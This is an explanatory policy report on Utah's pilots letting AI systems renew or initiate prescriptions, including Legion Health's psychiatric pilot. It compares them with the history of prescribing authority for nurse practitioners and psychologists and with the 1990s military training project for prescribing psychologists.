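# Autonomous AI prescribing in psychiatry: lessons from psychologists and nurse practitioners who gained prescribing authority

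## Who may prescribe psychiatric drugs, and how that has changed

Each US state decides which professions have prescribing authority, the legal power to order prescription drugs for a patient. Physicians held nearly all of it for most of the twentieth century. In the 1970s states began extending it to nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with graduate clinical training and can diagnose patients. Around 2000 a few jurisdictions began to do the same for prescribing psychologists, who have a doctorate in psychology, additional training and a state certificate to prescribe psychiatric drugs. In January 2026 Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, and it has since authorised one pilot limited to psychiatric drugs.

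The *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) of the American Psychiatric Association, the main professional body of US psychiatrists, uses "AI prescribing" for everything from software that drafts a recommendation for a physician to software that renews a prescription by itself. A renewal authorises again the same drug and dose that a clinician already prescribed. Autonomous AI prescribing is narrower and means that the system authorises the drug without a clinician first reviewing that individual decision.

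### State licences and the boards behind them

A professional licence is a state's permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. For each health profession, the legislature passes a statute, usually called a practice act, that sets out what its members may do, known as their scope of practice. Physicians have the widest scope, and other professions may do parts of the same work. Dentists, optometrists and podiatrists, for example, may prescribe from a limited list of drugs, called a formulary.

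Each state writes its own prescribing laws, so clinicians with the same training can have different powers in different states. A nurse practitioner may be able to prescribe an antidepressant independently in one state, under full practice authority, but need a collaborative agreement in another. Such an agreement is a written arrangement under which a physician oversees or consults with the prescriber.

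Licensing boards run the system from day to day. Most of their members come from the profession, usually with a few members of the public. A board checks an applicant's degree and examination results, writes detailed rules under the statute, hears complaints, and can suspend or revoke a licence. Boards in different states often use the same examination. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) maintains the one that psychologists sit before they may prescribe.

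A licensing board cannot expand its profession's scope of practice, because only the legislature can change the practice act. Arguments over who may prescribe therefore take place mostly in state legislatures, where most bills fail. In 2025, bills to let psychologists prescribe failed in nine states, according to Garvey (2025), *Put focus on real fixes for America's mental health care shortage*, an article from the American Medical Association, which opposes such bills.

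Utah has added another route. In May 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that suspend named state rules for one AI product for a limited time and on set conditions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. The physicians on the medical board have less say, and officials declined when they asked the state to halt the first prescribing pilot in April 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*.

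### What the federal government controls

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs for sale as safe and effective for stated uses and determines which ones require a prescription. Clinicians may also prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, a practice known as off-label use. Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe them, and the states, rather than the FDA, issue those licences.

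Federal law regulates controlled substances more strictly than other drugs because of their potential for abuse. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts them into five schedules by risk. Anyone who prescribes them needs state authority first and then a separate registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Even if a state lets a profession prescribe stimulants, each member who prescribes them must still register.

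The FDA also regulates medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses or treats, but how this applies to a prescribing system is unsettled. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, notes that the FDA has previously deferred to state frameworks where state law authorises the conduct. The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026), reported that neither state nor federal law technically lets AI programs handle prescriptions, that Utah waived the requirements, and that the FDA has signalled no plan to intervene.

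Utah could waive only its own requirements, though. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, makes this point in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and asks whether such a system is a device that needed FDA review before launch. The FDA's restraint is a choice about enforcement that later leadership could reverse.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and many disabled people, lets nurse practitioners bill it directly and pays them 85 per cent of the physician rate.

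### The main classes of drug

Psychiatric drugs fall into a handful of classes, and the classes differ a good deal in how closely someone has to watch the patient.

- Antidepressants, chiefly the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) such as sertraline, treat depression and most anxiety disorders, and the common ones are not controlled substances.
- Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and serve as an add-on in depression, but older adults who take them die at a higher rate, and clinicians often give them off-label to calm people with dementia.
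- Mood stabilisers, meaning lithium and several epilepsy drugs, prevent the highs and lows of bipolar disorder, and lithium requires regular blood tests because the toxic dose lies close to the useful one.
- Benzodiazepines such as alprazolam relieve anxiety and bring on sleep quickly, cause dependence, and are controlled substances.
- Stimulants such as methylphenidate treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and sit in Schedule II, the strictest schedule for drugs with an accepted medical use.

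Benzodiazepines show that prescribing can change considerably without any change in who may prescribe. US benzodiazepine prescriptions fell from 110 million to 81 million between 2017 and 2023, according to *Benzodiazepine prescribing patterns among Medicare providers, 2017 to 2023*, although they rose by about half relative to enrolment in Medicare's drug plans.

Utah's psychiatric pilot is limited to milder drugs. It covers maintenance drugs such as SSRIs and excludes controlled substances and antipsychotics, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

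### Who writes the prescriptions now

Psychiatrists are physicians who specialise in mental illness, and there are too few of them in most of the United States. Gallios (2026) reports in *Prescriptive Authority for Psychologists is a Public Health Imperative* that 75 per cent of counties have no psychiatrist. Gallios is a psychologist who campaigns for prescribing authority, and the figure overstates the shortage for the average patient because counties without psychiatrists tend to have small populations.

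Even so, there is a shortage of psychiatrists. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration expects demand to keep exceeding supply, especially in rural areas, and many practicing psychiatrists are near retirement. Utah's AI office says that most of the state's counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. The state uses that shortage as its main argument for the psychiatric pilot.

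Primary care clinicians have long done much of the psychiatric prescribing. Among Medicare patients with a serious mental illness in 2018, primary care clinicians in urban areas wrote 45 per cent of antipsychotic prescriptions and at least half of the prescriptions in every other class of psychiatric drug. So a typical antidepressant prescription comes from a family doctor or a nurse in the same practice, and a psychiatrist may never see the patient.

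The best recent data on changes in who prescribes psychiatric drugs cover antipsychotics, the class that most calls for a specialist. In *Shifts in Antipsychotic Prescribing by Clinician Type for Medicare Part D Beneficiaries*, Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted every antipsychotic prescription filled through Part D, Medicare's drug coverage, from 2013 to 2023. They grouped prescribers into psychiatrists, primary care physicians, other physicians, and a combined category of advanced practice nurses and physician assistants. Most advanced practice nurses are nurse practitioners. Physician assistants have graduate medical training and usually work with a supervising physician.

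| Share of Medicare antipsychotic prescriptions | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Primary care physicians | 33.0% | 23.8% |
| Advanced practice nurses and physician assistants | 13.8% | 39.6% |

In ten years, nurses and physician assistants went from a distant third to first in antipsychotic prescribing, and their share in rural areas reached 45 per cent. Nearly all of the growth came from new prescribers. Their number rose from 19,554 to 63,154, while the average stayed at roughly 150 to 160 prescriptions each per year.

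The number of psychiatrists in the data fell by only about 8 per cent, but the average psychiatrist wrote a fifth fewer antipsychotic prescriptions for Medicare patients. This may be partly because psychiatrists opt out of Medicare more often than doctors in any other specialty. In 2024, 8.1 per cent of them had opted out.

The study counts prescriptions and does not measure whether patients did better or worse. It also does not separate psychiatric nurse practitioners, who train specifically in mental health, from family nurse practitioners, who do not. Among states with few psychiatrists, those in the South relied more on primary care physicians, while those in the West and Midwest relied more on nurses and physician assistants. Many western states have long let nurse practitioners work without a physician, which fits this pattern, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether the laws caused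 it.

It is also unclear whether older Americans are taking more of these drugs. Kim and colleagues found that prescriptions per Part D enrollee fell from 0.63 to 0.46. *Older adults increasingly prescribed antipsychotics*, from the American Association of Psychiatric Pharmacists (AAPP), describes a study of more than 8 million people aged 65 and over in which the rate of use rose from 2.67 to 4.05 per 100 people between 2015 and 2024. Both may be right, because Kim and colleagues counted filled prescriptions across enrollees of all ages, while the other study counted older users. Both studies found that psychiatrists are writing fewer prescriptions for these drugs.

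### How the law changed

The legal changes came slowly for nurses, more slowly still for psychologists, and quickly for software.

- 1970s: States began to add diagnosis and prescribing to the scope of practice of specially trained nurses, with Idaho first in 1971. After the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, endorsed full practice authority in 2010, many more states dropped the requirement for a physician's involvement.
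- 1984: Hawaii's legislature took up the first state proposal to let psychologists prescribe. It did not become law.
- 1999: Guam, a US territory, passed the first law giving psychologists prescribing authority.
- 2002 and 2004: New Mexico and then Louisiana became the first states to do so.
- 2014 to 2017: Illinois, Iowa and Idaho followed, in that order.
- By 2024: Colorado and Utah had brought the total to seven states, as Pharmacy Times' *States Grant Prescribing Authority to Psychologists* (2025) records.
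- January 2026: Utah announced an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews common prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents it as the first state-approved programme of its kind.
- March 2026: Utah signed a second agreement, with the virtual clinic Legion Health, for psychiatric drugs only. In early December Legion had yet to start and was planning to launch by the end of the year.
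- April 2026: Vermont's governor signed a law under which psychologists can begin prescribing in July 2029.
- July 2026: Hawaii's law took effect, 42 years after its first attempt, as a three-year pilot at health centres on two islands. Becker's Behavioral Health's *2 states join in expanding psychologist prescribing authority* counts nine states with such laws.
- September 2026: Utah's first pilot for initial prescriptions began, in which an AI system starts patients on acne creams and gels.

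Some psychologists also prescribe in federal jobs. ASPPB's *Prescriptive Authority for Psychologists* lists the Department of Defense, the Public Health Service and the Indian Health Service.

Laws allowing psychologists to prescribe did not always produce prescribers. Robiner, Tompkins and Hathaway (2019), in *Prescriptive authority*, found 171 psychologists with the power to prescribe, 104 in Louisiana and 67 in New Mexico. Illinois, Iowa and Idaho had none, and Guam still had none almost twenty years after its law passed. By 2024 the national total was only 226, according to Garvey. Any record of how psychologists prescribe therefore covers a few hundred people at most, compared with tens of thousands of nurse practitioners.

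Nurses and psychologists gained prescribing authority through statutes, which legislators debated in public and which apply to anyone who meets the requirements. Utah instead gave AI systems authority through contracts with individual companies. The Legion agreement lasts twelve months, and the state says that signing it is not an endorsement of the technology. Arizona and Texas have set up similar programmes for testing AI under relaxed rules, and Wyoming was preparing one at the start of 2026.

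Before letting nurses or psychologists prescribe, a state had to decide how much training to require, which drugs to allow, how long a physician should supervise them, and who would be responsible for mistakes. Utah now faces the same decisions about software. It has to work out which of the earlier requirements still protect patients when the prescriber has no professional education, holds no licence of its own, and can handle thousands of requests at once.

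## How AI renewal of prescriptions works in Utah

Utah's first contract for an AI prescriber is with Doctronic, a start-up whose free chatbot answers health questions and offers users a $39 video visit with a doctor. Later contracts largely follow the same plan. Doctronic, the state's AI policy office and the Division of Professional Licensing signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the signed contract, despite its title. Its attachments are a list of suspended rules, a formulary of 192 drugs and Doctronic's proposal for how the system should work, which the company must follow.

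Most of the 192 drugs treat physical conditions such as high blood pressure, but eleven are antidepressants. Psychiatric patients could therefore use Doctronic before Utah had a psychiatric pilot.

### One renewal, step by step

For example, under Doctronic's proposal, a renewal request from a patient who has taken sertraline for a year and has no authorised refills left would proceed as follows.

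1. The patient opens a free account. Before the AI system discusses the prescription, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state. The patient has to acknowledge this.
2. An outside identity company confirms who the patient is, to a federal standard for proving identity online. This also stops one person from collecting several renewals through several accounts.
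3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system reads the drug, dose and instructions from the picture and checks that the name matches. If it cannot make the match, the request ends there and the patient gets an email address for technical support.
4. The system queries Surescripts, the network that carries electronic prescriptions between prescribers and pharmacies, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
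5. The AI system interviews the patient. It confirms how the patient takes the drug and for what condition, then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
6. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal looks appropriate, it sends a 30, 60 or 90-day prescription to the patient's pharmacy. It escalates to a physician if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient may be having a complication from the drug.
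7. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, either fills it or refers it to a Doctronic physician.

Patients can ask for a human physician at any point, and they can renew each drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician. Each renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore.

Steps 3 and 4 confirm that a clinician prescribed the drug at that dose. Most of the other information comes from the patient's own answers. The original agreement does not require Doctronic to check the records kept by the patient's regular doctor, so a patient who forgets a diagnosis or an abnormal blood test may get a renewal that their own doctor would have questioned.

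Doctronic replies in the proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. That is a fair comparison with a busy practice, although the practice has the patient's chart. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access to the record against the limited information that clinicians across the country already work with when they renew. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for the medical board list "Improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the pilot.

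### Which rules the state suspended

Under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain rules against a company while the company keeps to the contract. The agreement does not change the law or license the software. In Doctronic's case, the unenforced rules fall into three groups.

The first concerns practising without a licence. Utah law prohibits anyone without a licence from doing the work of a licensed profession, and authorising a prescription is such work. The division agreed not to enforce this against Doctronic, but only when the company uses its AI system to authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription.

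The second group comes from the state's telehealth law. A human telehealth provider must document the patient's clinical history and symptoms before prescribing, and may not prescribe to a patient they don't know based only on a history the patient supplied. The state treats Doctronic as meeting these requirements if its system follows the workflow above. It also excused the system from keeping medical records and making them available to the patient. The waiver on patient-supplied histories may be the most clinically important one, because the workflow depends so much on the patient's answers.

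Under the third group, the division will not discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber on renewals, provided that the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A physician who talks to the patient is subject to the ordinary rules. The suspended provisions include parts of the practice acts for nurses, psychologists, physicians and physician assistants, so in principle a prescribing psychologist could be the named prescriber. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the named prescriber is always a licensed physician.

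The legal position of pharmacists is less certain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours the pilot, argues that a pharmacist who relied on an AI-generated authorisation outside a supervised programme could break scope-of-practice rules, because most pharmacy laws assume that a physician approves each renewal. The Doctronic agreement lets the AI system send a renewal authorisation to a licensed pharmacist, which implies that the pharmacist may act on it. However, the agreement's promises not to enforce cover the company's system and clinicians but do not mention pharmacists.

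Everything else stays in force, including federal law, privacy law and the patient's right to sue. The relief covers only renewals, not Doctronic's other services. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the suspended rules apply again. This makes the permission to prescribe much less secure than a licence. A nurse practitioner can contest a revocation before the board, whereas the office maintains that a company has no property right in taking part.

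Getting an agreement now takes longer than it did for Doctronic. The office checks the proposal's scope, sends it to outside clinicians, and then takes it to the medical board's AI working group. Most applicants go through several rounds of revision. The board set up the working group in 2026, after Doctronic had signed.

### How much a clinician still does at each stage

Doctronic's proposal divides the pilot into three phases, and the AI system's independence differs greatly between them.

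In Phase 1, a Utah physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The system gathers the information and recommends a decision, but the physician makes it, so this phase is not autonomous AI prescribing. The arrangement is similar to a doctor signing off on a refill that a nurse might have prepared.

In Phase 2 the system autonomously sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review them afterwards. They review every case for the first 1,000 patients, but a patient may have taken the drug for some time before the review. In Phase 3 physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, and the rest go out unreviewed.

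The office's FAQ says that a licensed physician signs and approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system." This wording can obscure the fact that a physician who approves refills through a protocol has approved a set of rules and may know nothing about the patient. Collaborative agreements between physicians and nurse practitioners can work similarly, with the physician agreeing to the terms and the nurse making individual decisions, but the nurse holds a licence that can be revoked and the AI system does not.

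The original agreement also left the standard for moving between phases rather loose. Doctronic had to measure how often physicians agreed with the system, how many requests it approved and how often prescriptions reached the pharmacy, but the proposal set no pass mark for any of these. The first 250 patients were to be counted together, regardless of which medication they were taking.

The office later changed the count to 250 renewals within each medication group, with each group moving to Phase 2 separately and only with the office's approval. It also removed butalbital (a barbiturate in some headache tablets) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats), leaving 190 drugs.

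Counting by group is an improvement, since a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may still handle antidepressants badly. How much it helps depends on how broad the groups are. If they are the formulary's nine classes, physicians would have to review 2,250 renewals before the whole list reached Phase 2. But the "Mental Health and Brain Health" class contains 21 drugs, including melatonin and treatments for migraine, dementia and Parkinson's disease, so Doctronic could qualify to renew antidepressants partly on its record with migraine tablets.

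Sources also disagree about how many cases physicians will review in Phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases in that phase, and Dinsmore gives a similar figure for the period after the first 250. The signed agreement requires a review of all the next 1,000, and the office's FAQ does not list a lower figure among the changes to the contract. If the lower figure is right, physicians would check about 100 of those cases instead of 1,000.

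About three months after Doctronic's pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in Phase 1, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. Fierce Healthcare, writing after the medical board asked in April for the pilot to be stopped, also described Phase 2 as still to come. Utah has not announced that any medication group has moved past Phase 1. So far it has reported only AI-assisted renewal with a physician's approval, and the results of that phase belong with the other tests of AI prescribing.

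The twelve-month term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state extended it. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to twelve months, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the end. According to the FAQ, there can be up to two extensions, but they are not automatic, and the office decides whether to continue past October. Early December coverage of Utah's pilots reported neither an extension nor a closure. Without an extension, the division could again treat an AI-authorised renewal as unlicensed practice.

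### The psychiatric pilot

Legion Health, which signed its agreement with Utah in mid-March 2026, has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas. It employs clinicians and builds software. The state presents Legion's pilot as narrower and more specialised than Doctronic's.

The system can renew a drug only for a patient who is stable on it. It cannot diagnose, start a drug, change a dose or switch a patient to another drug. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists the excluded drugs, which include benzodiazepines, sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate and any drug that needs new laboratory work or heart monitoring for a safe renewal.

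Accounts of the permitted drugs differ. TechRepublic lists thirteen from the agreement, including sertraline, fluoxetine, bupropion, trazodone and mirtazapine. Pennic (2026), in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*, lists only five, all SSRIs or close relatives. Legion may have narrowed its plans before launch, or the shorter list may only give examples. Neither list includes the older tricyclic antidepressants, which are more dangerous in overdose. Doctronic's general formulary includes two of them, nortriptyline and doxepin, so the specialist psychiatric pilot is more cautious on this point.

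For patients, the process resembles Doctronic's. They learn that AI is involved and must opt in. They show a government ID, take a selfie for a biometric match, verify the prescription and answer a few questions about how they are doing. If nothing raises a concern, the renewal goes to the pharmacy.

The main difference is in what makes the system stop. Doctronic's proposal describes its automatic triggers in general terms, such as clinical complexity or conflicting information. Legion's agreement names them:

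- thoughts of suicide or self-harm
- signs of mania or its milder form, hypomania
- a change in pregnancy status
- severe side effects
- worsening symptoms, or a drug that has stopped working
- an identity or a prescription that does not match

Any of these triggers sends the case to a Utah-licensed clinician, as does a request from the patient or the pharmacist. Specific triggers are easier to test than general ones, because an evaluator can present the system with a patient who has suicidal thoughts and see whether it stops. They still depend on what the patient reveals. People who are becoming manic often feel unusually well and may sincerely say they are fine.

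Another weak point is the response time, which is slow for a patient who has just reported suicidal thoughts. According to TechRepublic, urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. That could mean three eight-hour working days. If it means the next working day, a request made on a Friday evening could still wait until Monday.

Legion's agreement sets numerical standards for its review stages, which Doctronic's first agreement did not, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. For the first 250 requests, a clinician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the AI must be above 98 per cent. For the next 1,000, the clinician reviews each case after the prescription is released, and the rate must be above 99 per cent. After that, the state requires monthly random samples, which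 Pennic puts at 5 to 10 per cent.

The system can disagree with clinicians in at most four cases in the first stage and nine in the second. These limits would quickly expose a system that is often wrong, but they are much less useful for detecting rare, serious errors. The office's documents also differ slightly on who does the reviewing. Its summary calls for a licensed physician in the first stage, while its public page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, calls for a licensed clinician, which could include a nurse practitioner.

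As with Doctronic, the AI system has no real independence until the second stage. For the first 250 requests, patients will have to wait for a clinician, although Legion's co-founder Arthur MacWaters has said that a routine refill should be "nearly instantaneous" when a medication is working well.

No patient has used the system under the pilot, as far as the company and the state have disclosed. On 2 December 2026 Constantin reported that Legion still planned to launch by the end of the year. Two days later, Pennic described the pilot in the present tense but did not report a launch. The agreement lasts twelve months. If that period runs from the signing, as Doctronic's does, it ends in mid-March 2027, and a launch at the end of December would leave about eleven weeks to work through 1,250 reviewed requests. Unless demand is high from the start, Legion will probably need an extension to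 reach monthly sampling.

### August AI and Nolla Health

In early October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew existing prescriptions in much the same way as Doctronic and Legion. Expect Fitness offers assessment and exercises for pelvic floor problems, including after childbirth, and prescribes no drugs. Nolla Health goes further than the others, because its AI system may diagnose acne and write the first prescription. According to Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the office says that independent technical auditors and academic health organisations will check developers' claims.

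| Pilot | What the AI system may authorise | Drugs | What must happen before it acts without prior review | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals | About 190 common drugs, including antidepressants | 250 reviewed renewals in each drug group, then state approval | First term over, extension unclear |
| Legion Health | Renewals | Antidepressants and anxiety drugs | 250 reviewed requests with over 98% agreement | Not started |
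| August AI | Renewals | Common maintenance drugs | Meet the benchmarks in its agreement | Authorised |
| Nolla Health | Acne diagnosis and first prescriptions | Creams and gels | Hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Authorised |

Controlled substances are off the list in all four.

Nolla prescribes mild drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe tablets, hormonal treatment or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. It must block or escalate requests from patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

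Nolla's first stage requires more from reviewers than the renewal pilots do because its system starts treatment. Two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription before it is issued. To move to weekly retrospective review, the company needs an agreement rate of at least 95 per cent over hundreds of cases, and the system must not have missed any hard stops, which are conditions that should make it block or escalate a request. The agreement threshold is lower than Legion's, possibly because two good doctors can choose different acne creams, while a renewal at an unchanged dose leaves less to disagree about. Missed hard stops are the mistakes most likely to hurt someone, and a high agreement rate cannot make up for one.

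In the final stage, physicians check at least 10 per cent of cases each month, along with every reported adverse event. A severe adverse event at any stage pauses the autonomous pathway and returns the system to full physician review.

Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, notes that the new pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review. None of them lets an AI system start a psychiatric drug. Doing so would be a much larger step than starting an acne cream, since antidepressants can increase suicidal thoughts in young people during the first weeks of treatment. The office has not ruled it out. According to its FAQ, nothing is excluded forever, and riskier uses require more evidence.

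## What new prescribers had to learn and prove

Utah lets an AI system prescribe alone once it has matched clinicians' decisions over a set number of cases. States require people to earn a degree, work with patients under supervision and pass an examination before they may prescribe. Much of the argument over how much training psychologists need goes back to a small military experiment in the 1990s, which supporters and critics of state laws that let psychologists prescribe still cite.

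### The Psychopharmacology Demonstration Project

In 1988 Congress told the Department of Defense to set up a pilot programme to train military psychologists to prescribe, partly out of concern about battle fatigue. The programme, called the Psychopharmacology Demonstration Project, admitted its first four students in August 1991. Thirteen psychologists, all with a doctorate in clinical psychology and a state licence, entered over four classes, and ten graduated.

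The department hired the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, a research society of about 600 scientists, to evaluate the project. The society's panel of psychiatrists and psychologists visited the students several times a year, set their examinations and later followed the graduates to their posts. Its final report, *DoD Prescribing Psychologists* (1998), is the fullest account of what the students learned.

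The first class attended the regular courses of the military's medical school for 1,418 hours over two years, because the project had no time to design its own. Later classes had 712 hours over one year, in standard medical school courses, shortened versions of others and two courses from the school of nursing.

| Subject | First class (hours) | Later classes (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, tissues and the nervous system | 341 | 139 |
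| Biochemistry | 160 | 57 |
| Physiology | 172 | 39 |
| How disease affects the body | 212 | 60 |
| Pharmacology | 133 | 123 |
| Clinical medicine and patient assessment | 366 | 260 |
| Seminar on psychiatric drugs | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 1,418 | 712 |

The four basic sciences at the top lost two thirds of their hours, while pharmacology lost only ten hours. The panel thought subjects such as anatomy and biochemistry were taught in more detail than a prescribing psychologist would need.

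It is hard to tell whether the shorter course produced weaker prescribers. One psychiatrist who supervised a graduate of each version saw no major difference in their medical knowledge. She put both at about the level of a third-year medical student and thought both were safe with adequate backup. This is one supervisor's opinion of two people, but it suggests that the extra 700 hours made less difference than one might expect.

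Every student also spent a year treating patients under psychiatrists, who had to countersign the first class's medication orders. The first class worked only on inpatient wards, where its two graduates treated 223 people and prescribed 41 different drugs. Later classes split the year between inpatients and outpatients, and two students in the last class treated 319 patients between them.

### What the evaluators found

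At the end of the classroom year, the panel gave students 175 to 200 multiple-choice questions on psychiatric drugs. After the clinical year, students took a similar test, wrote an essay and sat an oral examination. For the last two classes, the oral had three rounds. In each, a student watched a 20-minute recording of a psychiatric interview, had 20 minutes to prepare, then spent 25 minutes presenting the case and answering questions. The panel judged that the students performed as well as psychiatry residents, who are physicians in specialist training.

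In spring 1998 the panel visited all ten graduates at work, read 14 of each graduate's patient charts, and interviewed their supervisors. It found no adverse effects from their prescribing and concluded that all ten were medically safe. But almost everyone it spoke to agreed that the graduates were weaker medically than psychiatrists. Estimates put their medical knowledge at the level of a third- or fourth-year medical student, and their psychiatric knowledge at that of a second- or third-year resident.

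The panel explained that both could be true because the graduates were aware of their limits and had shown that they "knew when, where, and how to consult." Some of the people it met considered prescribers safe only if they had finished medical school and a residency, a standard no graduate could meet. Robiner and colleagues, who are critical of the current training for psychologists, point out that medical students at this level need close supervision and do not practise independently. So part of the dispute is whether a good record can make up for missing training.

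The record was fairly short. Some graduates had been prescribing for almost four years and others for nine months. Most of their patients were adults under 65 with depression, anxiety or trouble adjusting to a new situation, and many were young and physically healthy. The finding of no adverse effects presumably means that nobody traced any harm to a graduate's mistake, because the report does mention a patient whose antipsychotic caused sexual problems.

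A clean record with few patients doesn't rule out rare, serious harm. If the ten graduates had treated 1,000 people with drugs and none had a serious adverse drug event, the true rate could still have been as high as 3 in 1,000. The project also had no comparison group. One supervising psychiatrist suggested that any future programme collect hospitalisation rates, suicides and symptom scores, and compare them with those of other prescribers' patients.

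### What the auditors found

Congress had ordered the project to end by June 1997 and asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to review it. GAO's *Defense Health Care* (1997) put the total cost at about $6.1 million, or $610,000 per graduate.

Much of that high cost per graduate came from the project's small size. The military wanted six students per class but never got that many. GAO estimated that 24 graduates would have cost about $365,000 each, and about $94,000 less than that without the outside evaluations, which cost $1.75 million, more than a quarter of the project's total.

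GAO objected mainly that the military did not need these prescribers, since it already had more psychiatrists than its wartime plans required. It also criticised the project's managers for setting no selection criteria until 1995, never clearly defining the graduates' role and repeatedly changing the curriculum. GAO said the first class had a third year because of a shortage of clinical experience, whereas the panel said it was because the medical school spread its courses over two years.

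The American Psychiatric Association, which opposed the program, welcomed the report in a press release headlined *GAO Condemnation of Defense Department "Prescribing Psychologist" Program Draws APA Praise*. GAO criticized the program as costly and unneeded, but it also concluded that the psychologists had shown they could prescribe within the military health system.

Two years later, GAO examined the quality of the graduates' care in *Prescribing Psychologists* (1999). Their supervisors, all psychiatrists, and the outside panel rated it good to excellent, and the graduates' personnel files showed no quality problems. Two people involved in overseeing or evaluating the project made allegations about some graduates. GAO found enough evidence for only one allegation, which the hospital's chief of medical staff considered insignificant.

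Each graduate still cost about $9,700 a year, or 7 per cent, more than the usual mix of psychologists and psychiatrists because of the training, whose cost GAO spread over an expected six years of prescribing. By GAO's estimate, a graduate would have had to prescribe for more than ten years to cost less. An earlier study by a military contractor had found the project cost-effective, but it estimated the cost of a year of classroom training at $39,969, compared with GAO's $110,028.

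### What a prescriber needs today

The panel concluded that two years of training could make a licensed psychologist a safe prescriber in the military, if one year was clinical and included at least six months with inpatients. Most graduates wanted a similar programme for others and thought the "short-cut" courses available at the time were a bad idea.

The states adopted shorter training. The American Psychological Association, the main professional body of US psychologists, recommends 400 classroom hours and supervised treatment of at least 100 patients. The table compares this with training in the other two professions. The hours in the table are averages that Robiner and colleagues took from small samples of programmes in 2014, assuming a 40-hour week for physicians, so current programmes may differ.

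| | Prescribing psychologist | Psychiatric nurse practitioner | Psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for entry | Doctorate in psychology and a licence, usually with no science courses | Nursing degree that includes basic sciences, and a nursing licence | Bachelor's degree with biology and chemistry |
| Qualification | Postdoctoral master's degree in psychopharmacology | Master's degree or doctorate in nursing | Four years of medical school, then four of residency |
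| Classroom hours in that qualification | 397 | 500 (master's) | 1,686, not counting residency |
| Clinical training | At least 100 patients | About 1,380 hours, including 622 in the master's programme | About 10,750 hours, including 7,680 in residency |
| Examination | 150 multiple-choice questions | National certification in the specialty | National licensing examinations, then usually a specialty board examination |

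A new prescribing psychologist also works under supervision for a period in most of these states.

The psychologists' examination covers many subjects for its length. A quarter of the questions concern pharmacology and its clinical use, 13 per cent differential diagnosis, and 9 per cent physiology and pathophysiology. It has no oral section and does not involve a patient. In Louisiana, a candidate who fails three times must take more courses, and one who fails a fourth time must repeat the whole programme.

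State rules varied widely when Robiner and colleagues compared the first five state laws.

- New Mexico required 450 classroom hours, 80 hours of practice in physical assessment, and 400 hours treating at least 100 patients.
- Louisiana and Idaho required the master's degree and broad clinical training, but their laws named no number of hours or patients.
- Iowa also required the master's degree, and left the details of clinical training to joint rules of its medical and psychology boards.
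- Illinois required undergraduate science courses, at least 60 graduate credit hours and 14 months of full-time training, with rotations in fields such as surgery, paediatrics and emergency medicine.

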